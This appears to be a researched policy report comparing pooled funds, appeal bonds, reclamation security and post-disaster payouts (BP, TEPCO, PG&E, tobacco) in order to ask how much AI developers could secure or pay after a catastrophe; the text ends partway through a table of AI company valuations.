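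The Eaton fire, which began near Los Angeles on January 7, 2025, and killed 19 people, may use up all of the pooled money. Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026) reported that fire officials had traced the fire to Southern California Edison's equipment. In October 2026 a judge ruled that Edison must face trial on a central claim in the lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026).

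Edison has started to settle. Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the company had offered victims more than $750 million through its own compensation program. No one can yet estimate the total, but the fund's chief financial officer told the council in May 2026 that the fire could fully deplete the fund. At the end of March 2026, the fund held $14.4 billion and had paid only $1.13 billion for two earlier fires, both caused by PG&E.

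California responded with SB 254, a law that closed the original fund to fires that started after September 19, 2025, and created a new account for later ones. The new account is supposed to provide about $18 billion, half from the utilities' shareholders starting in 2029 and half from customers between 2036 and 2045. It held nothing in mid-2026, whereas most of the original fund's money had been posted. The law also allows for bonds to finance Eaton claims if the original fund runs out before the new account is in place, according to Utility Dive's *Wildfire recovery*.

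Even the new $18 billion account may be too small. Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026) describes a study by the fund's administrator, which found that a fund would need about $36 billion, twice the size of the new account, to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

### The federal oil spill fund

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund spreads its costs much more widely. Its money has come mainly from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, plus fines and money recovered from companies that caused spills. The company responsible for a spill is supposed to pay first. If that company is unknown, refuses to pay or cannot afford to, the fund pays and the government then tries to get the money back.

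The fund works well for small and medium-sized spills, including those from ships whose owners have disappeared, but it was never large enough for the worst ones. Under the rules in force in 2010, it could spend at most $1 billion on any one spill, a twentieth of what BP agreed to provide after Deepwater Horizon. Every company pays the same tax per barrel, so any incentive to be careful comes from the government's right to recover its costs from the company at fault.

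### What a pool needs

A pool works best with many members. Each of the 95 reactors in the nuclear pool accounts for about 1 percent of the premiums, so the pool can raise $15 billion by charging at most $158 million per reactor. It is less diversified than this suggests, because some companies own many reactors. California's pool has only three utilities, which all face the same droughts. On the day the Eaton fire began, more than a dozen fires broke out across Southern California.

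The members of a pool also need to pose similar risks, or the safer ones will object to subsidizing the others. Large American reactors are similar enough for a flat charge per reactor because they all use ordinary water for cooling and the NRC inspects them all. AI developers differ more. Some sell access to models on their own servers, where they can withdraw a dangerous model, while others publish models that anyone can download and keep. A pool might base charges on how much computing power each developer uses, but no one has shown that this tracks risk as well as the number of reactors does.

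Finally, someone must be able to make members pay for a disaster they did not cause. The NRC can revoke a reactor's license if its owner doesn't pay. No American agency licenses AI models, so a regulator would need a similar new power or would have to collect the money in advance. Collecting it after a disaster would be especially risky if the disaster frightened investors away from the whole industry, because every member would then find it harder to raise money at once.

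Few companies could join such a pool. The clearest American candidates are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), and adding Amazon and Microsoft makes seven. Including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would bring the number to ten, but an American regulator would have trouble making them pay.

Seven companies each paying the premium charged for one reactor would raise $1.1 billion. To match the reactor owners' $15 billion, each would have to promise $2.1 billion. If one of the seven went bankrupt, the pool would lose 14 percent of its money, and the company most likely to go bankrupt would be the one that had caused the disaster.

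## What are the largest bonds asked of single companies, and why are they not larger?

A bond requires one company to provide all the security itself, whereas the nuclear and wildfire pools divide a bill among several companies. The largest bonds demanded of single companies have come from courts hearing lawsuits over money. Exxon put up $6.75 billion, about 0.5 percent of OpenAI's valuation in November 2026, while it appealed the damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. This appears to be the most any single company has secured in this way. Texaco and Philip Morris each faced a demand for roughly twice as much, and neither met it.

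### How an appeal bond works

A company that loses a lawsuit can appeal, but the winner may start seizing the company's property in the meantime. An appeal bond stops the seizures. The loser provides security, usually through a surety, and if the appeal fails the winner can collect from the bond.

An appeal bond protects the winner at trial from delay and from losing priority to other creditors. Without it, the winner is an ordinary creditor, and if the company pledges its assets to a bank during the appeal, the bank gets paid first. Rendleman (2006), in *A Cap on the Defendant's Appeal Bond*, notes that a typical federal appeal took about a year in 2005 and that the largest cases take much longer.

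He describes two ways of setting the amount. Federal courts start with the full judgment, but a judge may accept less if the company shows good cause. One federal appeals court let a utility go without a bond, partly because it was "good for the $181 million" at stake. Other courts had no such discretion. Texas required at least the full judgment, and Mississippi required 125 percent of it.

Mississippi's appeal-bond rule gave plaintiffs who won at trial a strong bargaining position. After a jury there awarded $500 million against Loewen, a funeral-home company, in 1995, Loewen needed a $625 million bond to prevent collection while it appealed. It settled instead for about $175 million.

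### Texaco and Pennzoil

In 1984 Pennzoil, a Houston oil company, thought it had a deal to buy three-sevenths of Getty Oil. Texaco then bought Getty at a higher price, and Pennzoil sued Texaco for inducing Getty to break the agreement. In November 1985 a Houston jury awarded Pennzoil $7.53 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages. With interest, the judgment came to $11.12 billion.

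The bond is reported as either $12 billion or $13 billion. Judge Brieant, who first heard Texaco's objection in federal court in New York, explains in *Texaco, Inc. v. Pennzoil Co* (1986) that Texas required a bond for the full judgment plus two years' interest at 10 percent. The interest adds $2.2 billion and brings the total to about $13.3 billion, which fits the "more than $13 billion" in Justice Powell's 1987 opinion for the Supreme Court.

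Before the judgment, the stock market valued Texaco at about $9.5 billion. Pennzoil's representatives thought Texaco's assets were worth $23 billion to $37 billion. Brieant found that even at those values, Texaco could not pay without reorganizing or selling itself off.

The verdict hurt Texaco before Pennzoil seized anything. According to Powell, Texaco had trouble getting credit, and suppliers refused to sell it crude oil on the usual terms. *The 40-Year Legacy of Pennzoil v. Texaco* (Curriden and Shrake, 2025) quotes one of Texaco's lawyers as saying that "there was not a sufficient bond capacity in the entire world" to cover the judgment.

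Brieant called the idea of a $12 billion bond "absurd" and asked for $1 billion instead. Texaco deposited 65 million shares in its Canadian subsidiary, worth $1.12 billion, rather than cash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Posts Pennzoil Suit Appeal Bond*. The deposit was worth a tenth of the judgment, and one analyst thought it cost Texaco nothing.

Brieant had set a low figure partly because he expected Texaco to do well on appeal. He thought fair compensation was at most $800 million. But in February 1987 the Texas appeals court left the $7.53 billion in compensatory damages in place and cut only the punitive damages, by $2 billion.

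In April 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal courts should have left the matter to the Texas courts. It did not decide whether the bond rule was constitutional. Texaco filed for bankruptcy within a week, which automatically stopped Pennzoil from collecting. According to The Battalion's *Texaco filing said to be 'bad move'* (1987), only Texaco's main holding company and two smaller ones filed, and Texaco stressed that it was solvent. It settled with Pennzoil for $3 billion that December.

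This case supports arguments both for and against limiting appeal bonds. The full bond would have exceeded Texaco's market value, and the demand for it helped push a solvent company into bankruptcy. But the reduced security would have covered only 37 percent of the settlement Pennzoil finally accepted, which was itself less than half of its award.

### Philip Morris in Illinois

In March 2003 Judge Nicholas Byron of Madison County, Illinois, ordered Philip Morris USA to pay $10.1 billion for misleading people who bought "light" cigarettes. Illinois law required a $12 billion bond. The company said the bond would bankrupt it.

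Byron lowered the bond to $6.8 billion in April. A state appeals court ruled in July that he had no power to do so, and in August he reinstated the original amount, as KFF Health News' *Illinois Judge Reinstates $12 Billion Bond for Philip Morris Appeal* reported. In September the Illinois Supreme Court restored the reduction.

Most of the $6.8 billion was a promise to pay. Madison Historical's *Price v. Philip Morris* (2018) describes a $6 billion promissory note and $800 million in cash, which the company paid in four quarterly installments. The note came from Philip Morris's parent, Altria, so it would have been worth much less if Altria had failed.

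The note paid 7 percent interest, or $420 million a year, in cash into the same escrow account. Three years of interest plus the $800 million comes to $2.06 billion, close to the $2.15 billion in the account by June 2006. So the cash posted reached 21 percent of the judgment after three years.

The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the judgment in December 2005. The smokers never received the cash, which went back to Philip Morris, and Madison County kept $17.6 million in interest.

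### What Exxon's security cost

Exxon was in a much stronger position. In 1994 a jury ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the 1989 oil spill in Alaska. During its appeals, the company provided security of $6.75 billion and later, for a reduced award, $4.8 billion. According to *Court orders ExxonMobil to pay $4.5bn for Valdez oil spill*, the later security was a letter of credit, so Exxon could keep using its own cash.

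The $6.75 billion security cost Exxon nearly $70 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Exxon must pay $480 million in interest over Valdez oil tanker spill*. That is about 1 percent of the amount secured, for litigation that lasted more than a decade. The Supreme Court eventually cut the punitive damages to about $500 million, so Exxon had secured more than ten times what it ultimately owed, before interest.

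A company with excellent credit, like Exxon, can secure billions of dollars at modest cost. Few doubted Texaco's credit before the verdict, but the judgment itself ruined it. An AI developer that had just caused a catastrophe would probably be closer to Texaco's position than to Exxon's.

### Why states capped appeal bonds

The push for caps came from a case far larger than any of these, in which a Florida jury in 2000 awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to a group of smokers who had sued several tobacco companies. Under the earlier rules, the companies would have needed a $164 billion bond to appeal. Florida's legislature had already capped the bond for punitive damages at $100 million, less than a thousandth of that amount.

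The companies also feared that the smokers would try to collect from company property in other states. Virginia, Georgia, Kentucky and North Carolina, all tobacco-growing states, passed caps of their own. Rendleman reports that North Carolina's legislature met in special session and approved its cap by 48 votes to 2 in one chamber and 115 to 1 in the other. It also passed a resolution urging the cigarette companies to show their gratitude by buying more of the state's tobacco.

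State governments had another reason to help. In a 1998 settlement, the tobacco companies had agreed to pay the states every year for the cost of treating sick smokers, and a bankrupt company might stop paying. The Missouri Senate's summary of its $50 million cap says it was meant to protect this money, and a sponsor's statement in the files of the Alaska Legislature gives the same reason for a $25 million cap. When Byron reduced the Philip Morris bond, the states were waiting for a $2.6 billion payment from the company, according to CBS News. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General welcomed the decision and noted that the states had suggested it.

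The caps then spread beyond tobacco. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-oriented group of state legislators, wrote a model law that capped appeal bonds at $1 million for most companies. By 2020, 41 states had passed some kind of appeal-bond reform, according to *The Applicability of State Appeal Bond Caps* (2020).

The American Tort Reform Association, or ATRA, which lobbies for the caps, lists them by state. These are some examples from ATRA's *Appeal Bond Reform*:

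| State and year | Most that a court can require | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2003 | $1 million for punitive damages | Any defendant |
| Texas, 2003 | $25 million or half of net worth, whichever is less; nothing for punitive damages | Any defendant |
| Tennessee, 2003 | $75 million | Any defendant |
| Wisconsin, 2003 | $100 million | Any defendant |
| California, 2003 | $150 million | Tobacco companies in the 1998 settlement |
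| Illinois, 2013 | $250 million | Tobacco companies in the 1998 settlement |

The most common cap in 2006 was $25 million. Most states lift the cap if a company is moving or wasting its assets to avoid paying. The Oklahoma Supreme Court struck down the state's $25 million cap in 2013.

Supporters of caps argue that without one, a company may have to settle or go bankrupt before a higher court can correct a mistake. There is some support for this, since higher courts threw out both the $145 billion award in Florida and the $10.1 billion award in Illinois. Rendleman accepts the argument when it is applied to punitive damages, but thinks many caps go too far. He would start with a bond for the full amount, let judges reduce it for good cause, and cap only the punitive part, so that injured people keep security for their actual losses.

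The caps could greatly reduce the bond an AI developer must post in a large lawsuit. If a Texas court ordered a developer to pay $20 billion in compensation, the developer could appeal with a bond of $25 million, or 0.125 percent of that amount. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, caps bonds only for tobacco companies. Other defendants there must ordinarily post a bond of one and a half times the judgment if an approved surety writes it, which would be $30 billion in the same case.

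### What a surety can carry

A $30 billion bond may be impossible to buy. A surety expects to recover anything it pays out, so it will back a company only for as much as it thinks the company could repay.

Rendleman found that a surety typically charges a fee of 3 percent of an ordinary appeal bond, although some judges have estimated 1 percent. The fee for a $12 billion bond would be $120 million to $360 million. Collateral is a larger obstacle than the fee. The surety usually wants cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee from someone else, so that it can recover its money even if the company fails. Texaco argued in court that it could afford to pay the judgment but not to post the bond.

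Sureties may also demand collateral after issuing a bond. Construction Defect Journal describes a surety that went to court to get more than $38 million from the people and companies that had guaranteed a failed builder's bonds. If a surety waits until a company is in trouble, the company may have few assets left to hand over.

American regulations also limit the size of each bond. The Treasury keeps a list of sureties that may write bonds for the federal government. On any one bond, a listed surety may carry a risk of no more than 10 percent of its capital and surplus, which is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. A surety would need $100 billion of capital and surplus to carry a $10 billion risk alone. Many large sureties have limits in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Berkshire Hathaway's American insurers are an exception, with about $300 billion of combined surplus at the end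 of 2023, though the limit applies to each insurer separately.

Several sureties can share a bond, and each can pass part of its risk to reinsurers. Twenty sureties covering $500 million each could write a $10 billion bond, but all of them would have to accept the same company's credit risk at the same time.

American companies together pay roughly $10 billion a year in surety premiums. At an average rate of 1 percent, that would buy about $1 trillion of bonds, spread over many building projects, licenses and court cases. Sureties can carry this much because the companies they back rarely fail at the same time, but a single enormous bond would expose them to the failure of one company.

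### Coal, oil sands and offshore platforms

Clean-up costs are easier to foresee than a jury's verdict, so regulators could in principle demand full security years in advance. In three large industries they have held far less:

| Obligation | Security | Estimated cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's coal mines in Wyoming | $61 million | $411 million | 15% |
| Arch's coal mines in Wyoming | $75 million | $486 million | 15% |
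| Peabody's coal mines in Wyoming | $127 million | $728 million | 17% |
| Alberta's oil sands and coal mines, end of 2014 | C$1.57 billion | C$20.8 billion | 8% |
| US offshore oil and gas, 2023 | $3.5 billion | $40 billion to $70 billion | 5% to 9% |

The coal figures date from the bankruptcies of Alpha in 2015 and of Arch and Peabody in 2016. Until then, Wyoming held only self-bonds for these amounts. In bankruptcy court, the state negotiated the right to be paid ahead of most other creditors, up to the amount the table lists as security.

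Alpha's case shows that a self-bond can be hard to replace in time. In May 2015 Wyoming decided that the company no longer passed the financial test and gave it 90 days to find other security for the $411 million. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline.

Wyoming did not have to pay. All three companies, or their successors, replaced the self-bonds with surety bonds and other security as they came out of bankruptcy. They could do this partly because the bankruptcies had wiped out billions of dollars of other debt. Even so, the replacements are evidence against the claim that coal companies could never have afforded outside bonds. The companies had avoided that expense while regulators accepted self-bonds.

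Alberta in effect lets mine owners count the oil still in the ground toward their security. Under a program that began in 2011, an owner makes a base deposit and generally owes more only if its assets fall below three times its clean-up liability or if it has less than 15 years of reserves left. The province's auditor general warned in 2015 that the program could overstate the value of those assets. A fall in oil prices would reduce both their value and the owners' ability to make new deposits. The regulator's estimate of the liability has since passed C$50 billion, while the security remains below C$2 billion, less than 4 percent of that amount.

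In the United States, offshore companies must plug their wells and remove their platforms when production ends. GAO reported in January 2024 that the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases the seabed, held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds for this work. That April the bureau issued a rule to increase that amount. It would require companies without investment-grade credit to post security unless their oil and gas reserves were worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning.

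The bureau expected the rule to bring in $6.9 billion of new security, raising the total to $10.4 billion, or 15 to 26 percent of the estimated cost. Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi and industry groups sued to block it. In May 2025 the Interior Department, under a new administration, said it would rewrite the rule so that companies could spend more on leasing and production.

The offshore ratio overstates the risk to taxpayers, because earlier owners of a lease remain liable if the current owner fails. When Fieldwood Energy went bankrupt in 2020, responsibility for some of the clean-up returned to companies that had sold it their old wells, including Apache. The risk is greatest for leases that never had a financially strong owner.

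### Industry pressure or the cost of capital?

Two explanations for low bonds fit much of this evidence. The first is that companies persuade governments to ask for little. Rendleman attributes Virginia's emergency cap to "hyperbole, forceful lobbying, and economic power" more than to sound public policy. The North Carolina resolution is hard to explain any other way. The offshore rule lasted about a year before the government moved to replace it, after the industry and three oil-producing states sued.

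Governments had their own interests in some of these decisions. The states wanted their tobacco money, and mining and oil regions want jobs and tax revenue. A regulator that demands full security may also cause the bankruptcy it fears.

The other explanation is that bonds are expensive, because they use up collateral and borrowing capacity that a company needs for its business. Texaco and Loewen are strong examples. The offshore bureau estimated that the $6.9 billion of new security under its rule would cost companies more than $500 million a year, or over 7 percent of the amount secured. Exxon paid only about 1 percent in total. The bureau's figure is much higher because the rule was aimed at companies with weak credit.

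The design of the caps helps distinguish the two explanations. If cost were the only concern, a cap would rise with a company's ability to pay. Mississippi's original limit for punitive damages partly did, since it was 10 percent of net worth up to $100 million. A flat $25 million cap gives a company like Exxon, which had shown it could secure $6.75 billion, the same protection as one that a larger bond would bankrupt.

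The cost of capital explains why a court could not get $13 billion from Texaco in 1985, but not why a state would ask a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars for $25 million. Low bonds for companies that strong are mainly a political choice. Large bonds are expensive for weaker companies, and a regulator can reduce that cost only by asking early, while the company still has good credit and time to build up the security.

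## What have companies paid after disasters, and who paid when they could not?

Governments have sometimes collected far more money from a company after a disaster than they had asked it to secure beforehand. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion, more than 400 times the largest guarantee the government could have required from it in advance under American law. BP could pay because its other oil fields kept producing. After the Fukushima nuclear accident and the California wildfires of 2017 and 2018, the companies responsible could not cover the costs on their own, and taxpayers, other companies, customers and the victims bore much of them.

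### The terms of BP's $20 billion fund

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Oil flowed for 87 days, and a federal judge later found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf. BP agreed to create the $20 billion fund in June, while the well was still leaking.

BP's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Trust Trust Agreement* (2010) let the trustees pay claims from people and businesses, court judgments and settlements, natural resource damages, and state and local governments' response costs. They could not use the money for fines or for claims by BP's own shareholders and partners. The fund did not cap what BP might owe.

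BP had three and a half years to fill its Gulf oil spill fund in instalments, starting with $3 billion in August 2010. The Justice Department wanted security for the rest, but BP provided none for almost two months. In October, it pledged a royalty on the oil and gas from its share of several large fields in the Gulf (BP, 2010). The royalty was limited to $1.25 billion a quarter, the size of the regular instalments, and $17 billion in total, the amount still unpaid.

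This arrangement was much stronger than an ordinary corporate promise. If the collateral lost value, BP had 30 days to add more. If BP missed a payment and did not make it up within 10 business days, the trustees could demand the whole remaining sum and seize the collateral. If the BP subsidiary behind the trust had failed, the oil would still have been there, though a fall in the oil price would have reduced its value.

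BP's partners supplied part of the money. In 2011 Anadarko, which owned 25 percent of the well, settled with BP for $4 billion, and MOEX, a Japanese-owned company that owned 10 percent, settled for about $1.1 billion. Two of BP's suppliers added $325 million. BP put the partners' payments into the trust, which reached $20 billion at the end of 2012, a year ahead of schedule. Together, the partners owned 35 percent of the well but paid BP less than a tenth of what the spill eventually cost.

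### What the law had required in advance

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the operator of an offshore well in federal waters to show that it could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the largest spill the well might cause. Operators could use insurance, a surety bond, a guarantee or their own balance sheet. After a spill, the operator was liable for the full cost of the clean-up, but the Act capped its liability for damages at $75 million.

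BP waived the cap. Its $20 billion fund was 267 times the cap and 133 times the largest advance guarantee the government could have required. The final cost of $65 billion was 433 times that maximum, but this includes fines and BP's own clean-up work, which the guarantee did not have to cover.

The cap does not apply to gross negligence, so BP might have lost its protection anyway. But the judge did not find BP grossly negligent until September 2014, and BP appealed. Fishermen and hotel owners who had lost a summer's income could not have waited that long. The facility that took over claims from BP in August 2010 paid more than $806 million in its first five or six weeks.

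The law has changed little since then. Regulators have raised the damages cap roughly in line with inflation, to about $168 million in 2023, which is less than 1 percent of BP's fund.

### How the bill doubled

BP's first estimate of the total was far too low. In July 2010 it took a charge of $32.2 billion, according to Oilfield Technology's *BP sets out Gulf of Mexico costs*. By March 2011 the charge had risen to $41 billion, of which BP had spent $19 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Puts Gulf Oil Disaster Cost at $19 Billion So Far* (2011). In July 2016 BP (2016) put the total at $61.6 billion. It rose to about $65 billion in January 2018, when Marine Technology News reported that recently resolved claims had cost about seven times what BP expected. A fund based on BP's July 2010 estimate, made after the well had stopped leaking, would have covered only about half the cost.

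Part of the increase came from a settlement with the federal government, five Gulf states and local governments. ECO Magazine's *Judge Finalizes $20.8 Billion Penalty for Deepwater Horizon Oil Disaster* (2016) gives the total, and the main parts were:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damage to natural resources, including $1 billion agreed in 2011 | $8.1 billion |
| Civil penalty under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion |
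| Economic losses of the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Claims of local governments | Up to $1.0 billion |
| Environmental damage discovered later, and changes to restoration work | Up to $0.7 billion |
| Cost of assessing the damage, and other federal claims | $0.6 billion |

The settlement and the earlier fund were similar in size, but they were separate commitments that partly overlapped. The $65 billion includes both, along with the clean-up, payments to private claimants and a $4 billion criminal settlement.

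BP has until 2031 to pay most of the settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* (2016) requires it to pay $12.6 billion toward the civil penalty and natural resources, at $869 million in most years. At a 5 percent discount rate, those payments were worth about $8.6 billion when the judge approved them, or 68 percent of the stated amount. BP also owes interest, most of it due at the end, but at a rate based on Treasury yields that were below 1 percent.

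This time BP's main American holding company guaranteed the payments, and the British parent backed that guarantee. BP pledged no oil fields. If the parent becomes insolvent or another company takes it over, the governments can together demand all the remaining money within 120 days. That could get them paid early in a takeover, but in an insolvency it would give them a larger immediate claim on a company that could not pay its debts.

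Taxpayers also bore some of the cost, because BP could deduct many of its costs other than the civil penalty. BP's $61.6 billion charge in 2016 came to $44.0 billion after tax, so lower taxes offset 29 percent of it.

At the end of 2025, the company still had $7.3 billion of spill costs on its books, according to BP's *2025* (2026). It paid $1.1 billion that year, less than 5 percent of its $24.5 billion in operating cash flow, and expected to pay about $1.6 billion in 2026.

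### How BP found the money

Before the accident, BP's market value was about $189 billion. By late June 2010, its American-listed shares had fallen from about $60 to $27, and its market value had fallen to about $85 billion. The $20 billion fund equaled 10.6 percent of the earlier value and 24 percent of the later one. If BP had raised the money by selling shares at the late June price, it would have needed to issue almost one new share for every four existing ones.

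BP did not need to sell new shares. It canceled three quarterly dividends, which saved almost $8 billion, and resumed dividends in 2011 at half the previous level. It also planned to sell up to $30 billion of assets within 18 months, choosing those it thought were worth more to other companies. By the end of 2012 it had agreed to sell about $38 billion. Oil fields were well suited to sale because buyers could value them separately from BP and run them without its help.

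BP's operations still brought in $8.9 billion of cash in the second quarter of 2010, before spill costs, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP reports $32 billion charge related to oil spill in gulf*. A regular instalment of $1.25 billion would have been 14 percent of that.

BP was also lucky that oil prices were rising. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $80 a barrel in 2010 and $111 in 2011. Borrowing had become harder, since the rating agency Fitch cut BP's credit rating by six grades in June 2010. If the oil price had collapsed then, as it did in 2008 and 2014, BP would have had less income and received less for the oil fields it sold.

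### TEPCO and the Japanese government

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese law made nuclear operators liable without limit but required them to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover per site. The company, known as TEPCO, had a market value of about ¥3.4 trillion before the accident.

TEPCO now expects compensation to reach ¥13.67 trillion, according to Japan IR (2026), a website that summarizes Japanese companies' announcements. That is four times the company's value before the accident and about $86 billion at April 2026 exchange rates. The same sum in yen would have been worth about twice as many dollars in 2011. The government cover arranged before the accident for this plant and a neighboring one paid ¥188.9 billion, or 1.4 percent of the expected compensation.

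Unlimited liability meant little once the claims exceeded everything TEPCO owned. In September 2011 Japan set up a state-backed body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep the company alive and the payments flowing. The arrangement works in four steps:

1. The government gives the body special bonds, which it can exchange for cash when TEPCO needs money.
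2. The body passes the cash to TEPCO as grants, and TEPCO pays the victims.
3. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies pay the body a yearly contribution, and TEPCO pays an extra amount when its finances allow.
4. The body uses those contributions to repay the government over several decades.

The other companies help pay for an accident they did not cause, much as American reactor owners would under Price-Anderson, but Japan created its pool after the accident and used public money first. In 2012 the body also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in exchange for a majority of the votes.

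By March 2026, TEPCO had received ¥11.48 trillion in grants, or 84 percent of the compensation it expects to pay, according to Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Allocation from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). Its market value was about ¥1.0 trillion in early April. TEPCO later received more grants, including ¥5.8 billion in July, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026).

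The government seems unlikely to get all its money back. TEPCO forecasts an ordinary profit, before one-off items and tax, of ¥276.6 billion for the 2027 financial year, or 2.4 percent of the grants so far. The government also planned to cover about ¥4 trillion of decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, but this would require a share price of about ¥1,500, more than twice the April 2026 price.

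In December 2023 the government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, including compensation, decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the plant. The dismantling estimate is especially uncertain because no one has removed melted fuel on this scale. In one quarter of its 2026 financial year, TEPCO recorded a loss of ¥905.6 billion for preparing to remove it, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Recognition of Extraordinary Loss* (2026). TEPCO plans to cut its costs by ¥3.1 trillion over ten years. It acknowledges in the plan that it lacks the financial strength to pay for Fukushima and its other needs at once, according to Yahoo Finance's *TEPCO Targets $20 Billion Cost Cuts as Fukushima Risks Force Strategic Reset* (2026).

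TEPCO still had millions of electricity customers, but the accident had both created the debt and reduced its earnings. It lost the Fukushima reactors, and its remaining nuclear plant stood idle for years while Japan tightened its safety rules. TEPCO had to buy expensive fuel to replace the lost nuclear power just as the claims arrived.

### PG&E and its victims' trust

PG&E, the largest utility in California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Its equipment had started several large fires in 2017 and the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people. PG&E expected claims of more than $30 billion and had about $2.2 billion of insurance for the two years. Its shares had been worth about $36 billion before the 2017 fires, but their value had since fallen sharply as investors sold.

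The bankruptcy court approved $25.5 billion of settlements:

- $13.5 billion for a trust to compensate individual victims and some others without insurance for their losses
- $11 billion for insurance companies that had already paid policyholders, and for investors who had bought such claims
- $1 billion for local governments

The insurers' $11 billion was all in cash. The victims' trust was to receive half its $13.5 billion in cash, some of it up to 18 months later, and half in PG&E shares. But the number of shares was fixed, and when PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020, the shares were worth a little over $4 billion instead of $6.75 billion.

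People who had lost their homes to PG&E's fires now depended on its share price for their compensation. Another fire could reduce what they received, and the price did fall in July 2021 after PG&E disclosed that its equipment might have started the Dixie Fire. The shares later recovered, and the trust sold them in stages at higher prices. But the trust has been able to pay only about 70 percent of the value of approved claims, so the victims have in effect borne the other 30 percent.

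Paying in shares meant that PG&E did not have to find all the money at once, and it let the victims gain when the company recovered. PG&E could recover because its network was intact and its customers could not leave. It raised about $9 billion from investors as it left bankruptcy, helped by the prospect of joining the state's new Wildfire Fund. Few investors would have put that much into a bankrupt company whose customers could leave.

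### The tobacco settlement

The four biggest American tobacco companies agreed to the largest payout in November 1998, when they settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. The payments were expected to total $206 billion over the first 25 years. The other four states had already settled separately for about $40 billion.

No one ever set aside $206 billion. The companies agreed to pay about $13 billion in the first few years, plus a yearly amount with no end date. The yearly amount began at $4.5 billion and reached $9 billion in 2018, before adjustments. It rises each year with inflation, or by 3 percent if inflation is lower, and falls when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Leaving out inflation and some smaller adjustments, the formula when sales are below their 1997 level is:

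yearly payment = base amount × (0.02 + 0.98 × cigarettes sold ÷ cigarettes sold in 1997)

The settlement works much like a tax on future cigarette sales. A $9 billion base payment falls to $4.6 billion if sales drop to half their 1997 level, and the companies would owe almost nothing if they stopped selling cigarettes.

Smokers paid for much of the settlement. Right after it, the largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. They could do this because many smokers are addicted, and because the states passed laws to stop smaller companies that had not joined from undercutting them.

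Many states sold bonds backed by the future payments to get cash at once, which also passed some of the risk of falling sales to investors. The bonds were the closest the settlement came to producing a large sum up front, and the cash came from the bond buyers.

### Income that survives the disaster

The four cases differ in how much money stood ready beforehand and in who paid the rest:

| Case | Secured in advance | Later bill | Who paid most of it |
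|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | At most $150 million required | About $65 billion | BP, with help from partners and tax relief |
| Fukushima | ¥188.9 billion | ¥13.67 trillion in compensation | The Japanese government first; TEPCO and other nuclear companies over decades |
| PG&E's fires | About $2.2 billion | $25.5 billion | PG&E's old and new investors; victims bore a shortfall |
| Tobacco | Nothing | $206 billion forecast over 25 years | Smokers, through higher prices |

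BP, PG&E and the tobacco companies could raise large sums because they still had income after the harm. BP had other wells, PG&E had customers who could not easily switch utilities, and the tobacco companies were still selling the product that had caused the harm. TEPCO lost much more of its earning power, and the Japanese government had to advance most of the compensation.

When a company with little income causes a disaster, it can pay victims very little. In July 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil exploded in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Victims and governments eventually shared a settlement of more than C$400 million, but most of it came from about two dozen other companies connected to the train or its cargo, which paid to end the lawsuits against them.

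Relying on future income also gives governments a reason to protect the company that caused the harm. States that depended on tobacco payments supported smaller appeal bonds for cigarette makers, and the Japanese government needs TEPCO to be profitable. The US Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012 and lifted the suspension in March 2014. BP's existing Gulf fields kept producing throughout. Closing them would have punished BP more severely, but it would also have removed the income that secured the victims' fund.

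BP could seal one well and keep pumping from the others, but an AI developer may earn most of its revenue from a few closely related models. If one of them caused a disaster and the developer had to withdraw them all, it could lose most of its income just as the claims arrived.

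## What are the leading AI developers worth, and how much could they pay out?

A developer that lost its income in a disaster could pay victims only from money it already held or could still raise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had roughly $240 billion in cash after it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That was 11 to 15 percent of its market value in early December, depending on which shares one counts. It has also agreed to spend nearly four times its cash on computing.

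### Valuations since 2024

Investors have revalued the AI startups every few months. The table gives two values for Anthropic after its listing. The lower one counts only existing shares, and the higher one uses a wider share count.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $157 billion | Funding round |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $300 billion | Funding round |
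| OpenAI | October 2025 | $500 billion | Sale of employees' shares |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $852 billion | Funding round |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Funding round, as reported |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Funding round |
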